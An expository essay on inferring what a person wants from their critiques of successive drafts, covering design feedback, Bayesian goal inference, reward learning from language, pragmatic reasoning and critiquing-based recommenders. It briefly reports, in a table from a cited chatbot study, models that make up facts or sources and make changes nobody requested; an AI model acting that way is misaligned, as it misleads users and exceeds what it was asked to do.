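# Inferring what someone wants from their critiques of successive drafts

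## What a critique of a draft tells and leaves out

People who ask someone else to write, draw or build something usually look at a draft, say what is wrong with it, and then look at the next one. The designer or computer program making the drafts has to infer from these critiques what the person wants. Researchers study this problem in recommender systems, image search, robotics and language models, and designers face it with their clients.

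Suppose a client who wants a concert poster looks at the first version and says "make it pop". The designer raises the colour saturation and sends the poster back, and the client says "Not quite." The trouble all along was that the band's name disappears among the dates, sponsors and ticket prices, and the client wants people across the street to see who is playing. The client has not said so, and may not have worked it out yet.

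### Kinds of reaction

Each version of the poster is a *draft*. A *critique* is a remark in words about a draft, such as "make it pop." The *latent goal* is what the person wants the work to achieve or be like, which nobody else can observe directly. Here, the client wants people across the street to see who is playing.

The client could have reacted in other ways. Opening the file and doubling the size of the band's name would be an *edit*, a direct change to the draft that leaves a before and an after to compare. Saying "Like the first one, but bolder" or picking one of two versions would be *comparative feedback*, which relates the wanted result to an existing draft. Scoring the draft 4 out of 10 would be a *rating*, from which the designer would learn roughly how unhappy the client is but not why.

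*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such reactions for machines that learn behaviour from people. A rating gives one piece of behaviour a number from 1 to 10. A comparison judges one piece to be better than, worse than or equal to another. A correction changes a piece of behaviour to make it better than the original. Every edit therefore contains a comparison, so when the client enlarges the band's name, they also reveal that the new poster is better than the old one. A description assigns a value to features rather than to a single example, as in "posters this crowded don't work".

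When Metz and colleagues trained simulated robots and cars on each kind of feedback, descriptions generally gave the best results. But a program generated those descriptions by averaging the true score over groups of similar situations. The result is therefore weaker evidence for critiques like "make it pop", because a person has to find the words and may choose the wrong ones.

The technical literature also uses "critique" and "comparative feedback" in other senses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists critique and natural language as separate classes of feedback, and includes as critique a yes-or-no verdict on one action, or even a brain signal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes comparisons with a benchmark or a human expert in comparative feedback.

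### Repairing the draft, inferring the goal, carrying the lesson over

When a client says "not quite" about a poster, the designer has to fix the poster and understand the client, and may have another job for the same client next month. A designer can do one of these well and the others badly.

Repair means producing a version of this poster that the client accepts. A designer can do that by sending variants until the client accepts one, without learning why that one worked. Inferring the goal means finding out why the client complained, and it can succeed where repair fails. For example, the designer may realise that the band's name is getting lost but have no room to enlarge it, because the sponsors' contracts fix the size of their logos.

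To apply a critique to later work, a designer has to work out its *scope*, the range of drafts and tasks the client meant it to cover. Suppose the client finally accepts a version with both a bigger name and louder colours. A designer who remembers this as "likes loud colours" may well make a garish programme for the same client's string quartet.

In an interview for *CritiqueCrew* (2026), a paper on design critique, a senior designer recalled being told that her work was "too messy". The remark became useful once her lead explained that the icons had too many colours and suggested specific fixes. "Too messy" could equally have meant uneven spacing or too much text, and fixing those would have left the colours unchanged.

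### The goal as a set of hidden weights

A little notation makes the gap between the critique and the goal easier to see. Write x for a draft and φ(x) for the list of its *features*, meaning measurable properties such as length, contrast or amount of jargon. A *utility function* is a rule that scores each possible draft by how well it serves the latent goal. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

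U(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each weight in w represents how much the person cares about one feature, and a negative weight means the person wants less of it. The designer can measure φ(x) but cannot see w.

The poster can be scored from 0 to 1 on three features: colour saturation, prominence of the band's name, and crowding. The client's weights for these are 0.1, 0.8 and −0.3 (the numbers are invented). If the first draft scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, its utility is 0.04 + 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.10. The designer then raises saturation to 0.9, but the utility rises only to 0.15, so the client says "not quite". If the designer had raised the prominence of the name to 0.8 instead, the utility would have been 0.50.

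The designer's revision was also a poor experiment. It changed only one feature, so the difference in value between the two drafts is w₁ × 0.5, which doesn't depend on the other weights. At best, the client's reaction is evidence that extra colour makes little difference. It isn't evidence about the name or the crowding, and the designer can't tell from "not quite" whether the second poster is better than the first.

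The same weighted sum appears in recent work on language models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives each person their own weights because a single score for everybody fails when people disagree. If 51% of an audience prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always picks the majority's answer leaves the 49% unhappy. The method learns the features from many people's choices between pairs of answers. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a few examples. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also combines shared scoring functions with weights for each user.

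Barreto and colleagues add that even the person whose preferences the features describe may not know what those features are. A client cannot use a critique to ask for more of something they have no name for. And if the designer's list of features leaves out how the poster reads from a distance, there may be no set of weights that reproduces the client's judgement.

A large name may help only when there is empty space around it. The formula is a plain sum, so it misses this unless someone adds a feature for the combination. It also assumes that w is fixed before the first draft, but some people find out what they want by looking at drafts.

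### Why people say "make it pop"

Rasmussen University's *5 Frustratingly Common Client Feedback Examples and How to Overcome Them* warns that asking for "pop" means very little to a graphic designer. Design102, a UK government design team, advises its clients in *Giving good feedback* (2021) to avoid "give it some pop" and be specific, for example by saying that brighter colours would suit the audience better.

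But the poster's designer tried brighter colours. A client who follows this advice but is wrong about the cause will make a precise request for the wrong change. Design102 also asks clients to describe the problem, as in "the text boxes look too cramped", and to trust the designer to solve it. This is probably the better advice, though it assumes the client knows what the problem is.

Often the client knows only that something is wrong with the draft. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 students a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous posters. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others answered questions about their studies. Everyone then chose a poster to take home. Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose the Monet or the Van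 Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. When the experimenters phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that when people are asked for reasons, they name attributes that are plausible and easy to put into words, and for a while they adjust their liking to match. A designer who presses the client on why the poster doesn't pop may therefore get a sincere answer that doesn't identify the cause.

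One small experiment is weak evidence, and this kind of research is also disputed more widely. Newell and Shanks argue in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgement fails to replicate. Dewey reviews the book in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*. Their warning is about the research in general and isn't based on a failed replication of the poster study.

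Even a client who has found the cause may not know the professional term for it. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, collected the words people spontaneously used for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. If people differ that much over the names of objects, we have little reason to expect them to agree on a word like "pop".

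Giving novices a list of design principles can make their critiques more helpful. In *Almost an Expert*, Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016) had 36 paid online workers critique weather dashboards by 15 design students, and gave some of the workers a list of principles such as "needs a clear visual hierarchy". The students rated each critique for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The list raised the novices' average from 5.76 to 6.69, close to the 6.79 that experts reached without it. But the students saw the text of the chosen principle along with the worker's own comment, so part of the gain may have come from the principle's text.

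The experts were still better at giving reasons. Among the critiques that students rated 9 or 10, about half of those from experts without the list contained a strong justification, compared with about a fifth of those from novices who had it. Yuan and colleagues measured how helpful the critiques seemed but did not check whether the students' next designs were better.

Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, studied the stage before any draft exists. They interviewed 11 designers, one of whom described clients who offer complete creative freedom and don't mean it. They then asked 50 mock clients to fill in a project questionnaire, in versions with and without ready-made choices and an AI agent. Both additions made the answers clearer but made the tool feel less dependable. Answers got top marks for clarity if they were complete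 sentences without significant grammatical problems, so a clear answer could still be far from what the client wants.

Vagueness also saves work, and it can be a sensible way to begin. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how two people keep their joint effort low: the speaker offers a simple phrase, and the pair repair or expand it until both accept it. *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2012) argues more generally that any efficient system of communication will be ambiguous as long as context helps to settle the meaning. On this view, "make it pop" is a first attempt at describing a change, and the designer should ask what the client means by it. Problems arise when the listener treats such a phrase as a complete instruction.

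### What stops people from giving chatbots better feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people give feedback to chatbots. They start from WildFeedback, a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback consisted of comments like "The flow is not natural".

To find out why, the researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding, research and writing, and five had little experience with this. The researchers compared the interviewees' accounts with the maxims of the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are relevant, truthful and clear and give the right amount of information. They identified four barriers, each involving a failure by the user and one by the chatbot.

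| Barrier | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the stated task | Restarts the chat or finishes the job alone |
| Verifiability | Makes up facts or sources | Skips the checking |
| Communication | Apologises or complies without asking a question | Struggles to say what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out, or makes changes nobody requested | Sends "try again" and little else |

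People in the interviews described the same difficulties as the poster client, almost word for word. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Another admitted to repeating the prompt "out of sheer laziness". Several inexperienced users had not known that they could give feedback. Nearly all the comments people described making were about the current output, and hardly any were about how the model should approach future work, so the comments contain little that would help with the next task.

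Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface running on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. The interface also offered shortcuts for common requests and tips on a message before the user sent it. In a separate panel called the "huddle", users answered short questions from the model until a complaint such as "this doesn't sound right" became a concrete request.

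Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks drew on personal experience, so the model needed the user's input to do well. The model's failure rate did not differ significantly between the two systems, so any change more likely came from the interface.

With ChatGPT, on average 32% of a participant's feedback messages referred to the goal or the criteria for success, compared with 58% with FeedbackGPT. The share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message grew from 242 characters to 585. Anyone trying to infer a goal from feedback may still find this discouraging, because about two thirds of the messages to ChatGPT didn't mention the goal, and about four in ten didn't even with FeedbackGPT's extra tools.

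The share of clearly worded messages rose from 78% to 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although participants felt that the new interface had helped them express themselves. Sharma and colleagues still counted some messages as vague, including "trim to 950 words", which gives an exact length but doesn't specify what to cut. Participants rated the finished texts about the same with either system (3.91 out of 5 against 3.87), and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback was still theirs.

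## Treating a critique as evidence about a goal

A designer who hears "make it pop" can simply obey, or can ask what sort of client would say that about this poster. Clients with quite different goals might say it, some more readily than others, so the remark is evidence about the goal even though it doesn't state one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

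P(goal | remark, draft) ∝ P(goal) × P(remark | goal, draft)

P(goal) is the *prior*, how probable the goal seemed before the client spoke. P(remark | goal, draft) is the *likelihood*, the chance that a client with that goal would say this about this draft. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The designer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. These results are the *posterior*, the designer's beliefs after hearing the remark. A goal on the list can be a phrase, such as "visible from afar", or a particular set of weights w in the utility function.

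### Two remarks about one poster

Suppose the designer thinks the client wants one of three things: a poster that people can read from across the street, a more energetic poster, or one that looks less cheap. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Visible from afar | Energetic | Less cheap-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "make it pop" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
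| Belief after "make it pop" | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Chance of "not quite" after the colour change | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Belief after "not quite" | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For "make it pop", the products are 0.20, 0.09 and 0.02, which add up to 0.31, so the probability that the client wants visibility is 0.20/0.31, or 0.65. The designer then raises the colour saturation, and the client says "not quite". A client who wanted energy would probably have liked the stronger colours, so the chance of "not quite" under that goal is only 0.2. A client who found the poster cheap-looking would almost certainly dislike them. The probability of energy therefore falls by more than half, while the probability of "less cheap-looking" doubles but remains small.

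Only the ratios between the chances matter. If clients with all three goals were equally likely to say "not quite", hearing it would leave the beliefs at 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06. A program that passes each remark along without recording what it changed between drafts is in roughly this position. "Not quite" doesn't mention colour, so someone who doesn't know that the colours changed has no reason to expect it more from one client than another.

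The same words could have been evidence against visibility if the designer had enlarged the band's name instead. The chances of "not quite" might then have been 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Belief in visibility would have dropped to 0.23, and energy would have been the most likely goal at 0.61.

Medlar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, present a method for interpreting a critique relative to the setting that prompted it. If a game character was moving at speed x, "too slow" implies that the best speed is above x. The method picks a random setting for each person, asks whether it was too much or too little, and estimates the ideal setting from the resulting ranges. It treats each answer as probabilistic evidence, so one odd answer can't rule out a whole range.

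As a demonstration, the researchers asked 60 people at a conference whether a jar held more or fewer jelly beans than a random number. Their answers gave an estimate of 455, close to the 466 they averaged when guessing the number outright. The jar held 568. Forty-seven of the 60 people found the comparison easier than guessing.

### Turning free remarks into numbers

A working system needs a way to turn a remark into a likelihood. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, using a two-player game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen collecting coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher could send any messages they liked.

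The method takes from each message a number ζ for how positive or negative it is and a list f of the features it concerns. How it finds f depends on the kind of message.

| Message | Kind | Features it concerns | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Whatever the learner just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | The shapes in that corner | +17 |
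| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow | −16 |

The likelihood is then

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

The sentiment should equal the weighted sum of the features concerned, plus random error with variance σ². *Bayesian linear regression* infers the weights w from the sentiments. It starts with a bell curve for each weight and narrows the curve as messages arrive.

In the study, each weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If a message with a sentiment of +13 names only blue squares, the estimate for blue squares rises to about 12.7 and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.7. If instead the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" after the learner has collected equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles, both estimates rise to about 16, but each standard deviation falls only to 3.6. The praise gives a precise estimate of the average of the two weights but doesn't show which shape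 earned it. "Not quite" is ambiguous in the same way, and the system can't use it without a record of what it last did.

In the games between 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds contained evaluative messages, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to teach computer learners. The basic version, which used only the stated sentiment, earned an average of 34.7% of the best possible score. A neural network that learned the whole mapping from the earlier games did about as well, with 35.0%.

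Another version added two rules about how people talk and reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. One rule treats a bare mention as approval, so "pink circles" means pink circles are good. The other lowers the weight of every feature the message leaves out, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. This version learned most from descriptions, as Metz and colleagues' simulated robots generally did, but here people had written the descriptions.

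The rule about omissions suits a game with nine kinds of shape and a teacher who wants to move quickly, but it would be risky with a poster. A client who asks for brighter colours and doesn't mention the date of the concert still wants the date to be right. The neural network also had trouble with descriptions of what was bad, because they were rare in its training data, and critiques of drafts contain many of them.

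### Why these words and not others

Both extra rules are simple forms of *pragmatic inference*, working out what a speaker intends from their choice of words. The best-known mathematical version is the Rational Speech Act framework. According to *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026), its central idea is that a listener reasons about what else the speaker could have said, and about the beliefs and aims behind the choice. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) divides this reasoning among a literal listener, a pragmatic speaker and a pragmatic listener.

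Suppose the client wants either visibility or energy, with equal probability, and has two phrases available. "Make it pop" suits both goals, while "make it livelier" suits only energy. A literal listener who hears "pop" stays at 50–50, and one who hears "livelier" is certain that the goal is energy. A pragmatic client anticipates this. If she wants visibility, she has to say "pop". If she wants energy, "livelier" works twice as well, so she says it two times out of three and "pop" one time out of three. A pragmatic listener who hears "pop" therefore compares a chance of 1 with a chance of 1/3 and puts 0.75 on visibility, because a client who wanted energy would probably have said "livelier".

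*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to people booking flights. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, someone could ask for it by airline or by price. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" suggests that the airline matters to them, but leaves open whether they like paying more.

The researchers paired online workers as customer and assistant. The customer received hidden weights for eight features, such as airline and price, and in each round described the best of three flights. The speaker model mixes two reasons for choosing words:

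P(words | weights, flights) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that the customer would say these words if they only wanted the assistant to book the right flight now. P_reward is the probability that they would say them if they were describing their tastes in general. The researchers set α to 0.5, which weights the two equally.

They then tested whether the inferred weights picked the right flight from new sets of three. The mixed model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the action part alone and 57.8% for the reward part alone. A program given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the rest, scored 60.2%. Most of the benefit came from treating the words as a description of tastes, and adding the action part raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. The test games were the 91 in which the players had scored highest,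 so the customers were probably clearer than most.

No fixed mixture suits every remark. Choosing the better of the two parts for each round, which requires knowing the answers, would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. The scope of a remark like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" is ambiguous, because it could express a lasting taste or merely identify a flight.

A language model can now supply the likelihood directly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What*, studied shopping conversations in which, for example, a customer agrees that some jeans are the right size but asks for other options. For each item in the shop, their system uses a model that handles text and images to compute how probable the customer's request is given that the customer wants the item, and given that they don't. It then ranks the items by the ratio of the two probabilities. On two sets of conversations, the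 system ranked the right item first 38.8% and 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% and 34.0% without this step. The shop's stock provides a ready-made list of possible goals, which a designer starting from a blank page doesn't have.

### Turning a complaint into a preference

Many critiques state what is wrong and leave the listener to work out what would be right. *It doesn't look good for a date* (Bursztyn, Healey and colleagues, 2021) uses the language model GPT-3 to turn complaints about recommended restaurants into preferences. The model was given ten complaints paired with preferences, such as "Too expensive" with "I prefer a more affordable place", followed by a new complaint and the words "I prefer", and it completed the sentence. For example, it turned "It doesn't look good for a date" into a preference for a more romantic place.

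The researchers judged the result accurate for 298 of 340 critiques, or 87.6%. Most failures were vague or missed the point. For example, "Jalapeños are my limit" became a preference for food without jalapeños.

To test whether converting complaints into preferences helped, the researchers searched customer reviews of 15 restaurants for the sentence closest in meaning to either the complaint or the preference. A human judge found that the top result matched what the customer wanted 25.6% of the time with the complaint and 57.4% with the preference. Searching for "I don't really like seafood" returned reviews about shrimps, tuna and scallops, while searching for the converted version returned reviews about beef brisket and chicken.

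Conversion improved the results for 170 of the single critiques, and three patterns accounted for most of these:

- In 24%, the customer implied the opposite of what they named, as when "too casual" meant that they wanted somewhere fancier.
- In 46%, the listener needed common sense. "It has a freaking band!" meant that the customer wanted a quieter place.
- In 22%, the customer ruled out one member of a group and implied the others, as with seafood and meat.

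Bursztyn and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to rank review sentences. Including the inferred preference improved the score for the top result by 19% to 59% across three tests, but in one of them the advantage disappeared when the score covered the top ten results.

Converting a critique into a preference keeps one reading and drops the others. A restaurant can be wrong for a date because it is noisy, brightly lit or full of children, and "more romantic" doesn't distinguish between these. Nobody asked the people who made the complaints whether the preference was theirs. A system that converts "make it pop" into "I prefer brighter colours" has made the same mistake as the poster's designer, and it has no record of the other readings to try when the client says "not quite".

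### How well language models update their beliefs

Bayes' rule requires keeping several readings open and adjusting them after each reaction. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. Because there were only 624 possible sets of preferences, the researchers could also apply Bayes' rule exactly. The exact calculation picked the right flight from new sets of flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% both times, barely better than guessing.

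Most of the other models also improved little after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models often fell back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The researchers then trained Gemma to imitate the exact calculation, including its wrong early guesses, and its accuracy rose from 57% after one round to 76% after five. Training on the correct answers helped less, with accuracy rising from 50% to 61% over the same rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought a well-informed guess would teach a model how unsure to be, while a correct answer would hide how little evidence there was for it.

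*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same trained models. The model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the exact calculation's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it favoured the calculation's second choice over its last.

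These models are all small or old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The models were also given a series of unambiguous choices as evidence. A remark in words is harder to use, because interpreting it requires knowledge of how people with different goals talk.

### When the model of the speaker is wrong

The likelihoods describe how a client talks, and they can be wrong. In the example with two phrases, the pragmatic listener assigned visibility a probability of 0.75 because a client who wanted energy would usually have said "livelier". If this client says "make it pop" about every poster, the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

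In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching it or to wrongly assume that they are not. In their example, a robot watches someone cross a garden and tries to infer whether the grass is off limits. A *literal* person takes any convenient path, while a *pedagogic* person wants to teach the robot and so always walks on the grass if it is allowed. If the person keeps to the pavement, a robot that expects teaching will conclude that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong an inference if the person was just walking.

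Milli and Dragan proved that expecting teaching from a literal person never gives a better result than taking a teacher literally. Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does:

U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, robot expecting teaching)

The left-hand step holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The right-hand step holds because the literal robot is, by definition, the best response to a literal person.

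They also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. The literal robot inferred the dangers more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference there was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach unevenly, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of them.

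These were movements, not remarks, and the extra rules about wording did help in the game with coloured shapes. But those rules captured habits the researchers had seen in real messages, and did not assume that teachers reason several steps ahead. In the flight study, Lin and colleagues also found no improvement when they added a further layer of pragmatic reasoning to the part of their model that describes tastes. It seems safer to learn how people phrase their complaints than to assume they choose every word strategically.

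Milli and Dragan use a small counterexample to show that a model can predict people's remarks better and still be worse at inferring their goals. For instance, a model might become very good at predicting when clients will say "I can't read the name", but this doesn't help with inference because nobody would misunderstand that remark anyway. If the model also gets worse at predicting who says "make it pop", its guesses about goals get worse even though its predictions improve overall.

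One safeguard is to let people check the inference. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options and then see plain statements of what the system would infer from their choice. They can confirm, remove or change each statement, and the system uses their answers in estimating the weights. A client could correct a wrong inference, such as "you prefer loud colours", before it did any harm. But the plausible reasons that students gave in Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment seem to have misled them, and a client might just as sincerely confirm a statement that is plausible but wrong.

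### When the real goal is missing from the list

Suppose the client wants the poster to match the band's new album cover, which isn't one of the designer's three goals. The client now says, "Could it look more like the record?" Clients with the listed goals would hardly ever say this, so the designer gives the remark a chance of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 under the three goals. Starting from beliefs of 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13, Bayes' rule gives 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The designer still looks fairly confident about visibility, because dividing by the total always makes the beliefs add up to 1, even when every goal explains the remark badly.

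The warning sign is the total of only about 0.01. Any exact sentence is improbable, so the designer has to compare this total with the usual one for remarks of that kind.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds a similar warning to a robot arm. In its example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. The method estimates a number β along with the goal. A β of 0 means the person's pushes look random given that goal, and a high β means the goal explains them well. If β is low for every goal the robot considers, the robot should learn little from the push.

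Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a wrong goal explains the person's input fairly well, which becomes more likely as the list of possible goals grows. Only more, and more varied, input will then reveal that the right goal is missing from the list. They tested the method on arm movements with a handful of features, far fewer than a client might care about in a poster.

Knowing that something is missing doesn't tell the designer what it is. The method in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) adds goals when none on its list fits the conversation, and drops unlikely ones. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models how people might do something similar, using observations to suggest a few plausible goals and Bayesian reasoning to filter out those that don't explain what happened. A goal invented to explain the latest remark will fit that remark, so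 the designer should test it against the earlier ones too. For example, the goal of matching the album cover would explain "make it pop" only if the cover is more striking than the poster.

### When remarks depend on one another

Multiplying the likelihoods of successive remarks assumes that the remarks are independent given the goal and the draft. Clients break this assumption when they repeat themselves. If the designer counts "make it pop" three times as three independent pieces of evidence, belief in visibility climbs from 0.50 to 0.79. If the client is only repeating a favourite phrase, it should stop at 0.65. Lin and colleagues noticed this repetition in the flight games, where customers kept mentioning the same prominent features, while the flights they chose continued to provide new information about other features.

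Some remarks make sense only as part of a series. A client might ask for a bigger name, knowing that it will crowd the poster, and then ask for smaller dates to make room. Taken alone, the first request suggests that the client doesn't mind crowding.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies the equivalent problem with two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. People had to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but could push only one arm at a time, so every push towards the right place distorted the bag until they had moved the other arm. The method evaluates each possible goal against the whole series of pushes. A goal's score rises if the movements after each push serve it well, and falls if the series took more effort than that goal required.

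Nine people each corrected the robots five times, and the method tried to identify which of three goals each person had. It was right 82% of the time. When it treated each push as independent, its accuracy fell to 31%, no better than guessing, because it inferred from the first push that the bag's shape didn't matter. Using only the final movement gave 53% accuracy. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final movement was about as informative as the whole series, since people could correct nearly everything. The order of corrections matters more when fixing one fault temporarily causes another, as enlarging the name does on a crowded poster.

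## Comparative feedback: "like this, but warmer"

A client who says "like this, but warmer" only has to describe how the poster in front of them should change, not the whole finished poster. Choosing between two posters requires even less, because the client doesn't have to name any difference.

In terms of the utility function, preferring draft A to draft B means that A has the higher score:

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

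The choice rules out half of all possible weightings. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the preference, so each set of weights that fits the choice has an opposite that doesn't.

### Two choices between posters

Suppose only two features matter, the warmth of the colours and the prominence of the band's name, each scored from 0 to 1. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which poster the client prefers, so the designer only needs to find their signs and their ratio. We can picture the weights as an arrow on a map, with warmth to the east and prominence to the north. Before any feedback, the arrow could point anywhere in 360 degrees.

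| | Chosen poster | Rejected poster | What the choice implies | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Warmth 0.3, name 0.7 | Warmth 0.7, name 0.3 | The name has a higher weight than warmth | 180° |
| Second choice | Warmth 0.7, name 0.7 | Warmth 0.3, name 0.7 | Warmth has a positive weight | 45° |

After the first choice, the client might still dislike both features, but dislike warm colours more. After the second, the arrow must point between north-east and north, so the client likes warm colours but cares more about the name.

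The second choice removed three quarters of the remaining directions. Choosing the cooler poster would have removed only one quarter. The designer could have guaranteed removing half by comparing a poster with more of both features to one with less of both. An answer that halves the possibilities carries one *bit* of information, and a choice between two drafts can't carry more than that on average.

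If the client had said "like this, but warmer" about the first poster they chose, the designer would have learned the same thing as from the second choice, without making another poster. This assumes that "warmer" refers to the colours.

People also choose inconsistently, especially when two drafts are about equally good. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, allows for this:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βU(A)) / [exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))]

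The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better draft. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. In the concert example, the first poster had a utility of 0.10, the one with louder colours 0.15 and the one with a bigger name 0.50. With β at 10, the client would choose the louder colours over the first poster 62% of the time, and the bigger name over the first poster 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a choice under this model makes some weightings less probable without ruling them out.

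### Critiquing restaurants and flats

Stating preference weights directly is a lot of work. Burke notes in *Hybrid Recommender Systems* that people would have to set a weight for every feature of a product, and that someone who switched from sports cars to family cars would have to revise all of them. *Example critiquing* lets people react to an item instead. *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1997) describes several programs that work this way.

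The restaurant guide Entree, which went online in July 1996, let users respond to a suggestion by clicking buttons such as "Less $$", "Nicer", "Quieter" and "More Traditional". Burke's *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering* gives the example of a user who likes Chinois on Main, a restaurant in Santa Monica. Entree suggests Yoshi's Cafe in Chicago, which also combines Asian and French cooking. The user clicks "Less $$" and gets Lulu's, which is cheaper and still Asian but has no French influence.

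Burke (1999), in *The Wasabi Personal Shopper*, explains how these programs respond to a click. When the user clicks "Nicer", the program discards every restaurant that isn't nicer than the current one, then sorts the rest by similarity to it, comparing cuisine first, then price, quality and atmosphere. The critique is therefore a *hard constraint*, which every result must satisfy. In a later version for wine, if too few bottles qualify, the program drops the least important similarity requirement and searches again, but it never drops the critique.

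Each click also records why someone rejected a restaurant. If one person wants somewhere cheaper than Yoshi's Cafe and another wants somewhere nicer, they have rejected it for nearly opposite reasons. Burke tested how useful this information is on logs of about 50,000 sessions. Each method had to pick the one restaurant of seven that a user had liked, with the help of other users' reactions. A method that compared people's reasons was right more than 95% of the time after seeing four of the user's reactions, and clearly beat methods that recorded only likes and dislikes. However, Burke counted the restaurant where a user stopped as one they liked, and some users may have just given up.

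Entree had no memory of earlier critiques. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, show why this matters with a student who is looking for somewhere to live. She asks for a low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so yet. Of the seven places on offer, the studio would suit her best. Four of the seven are enough to show the problem:

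| | Rent (Swiss francs) | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
| Cheaper apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| Studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| Dearer apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

A program without a memory first shows her the room. She asks for something unfurnished and gets the cheaper apartment. She then asks for somewhere within ten minutes and gets the more expensive apartment, because the program rates it as more similar to the cheaper one than the studio is. When she asks for something cheaper, she gets the cheaper apartment again. This cycle could repeat forever without her seeing the studio, partly because the program looks for another apartment even though she doesn't mind what type of place it is.

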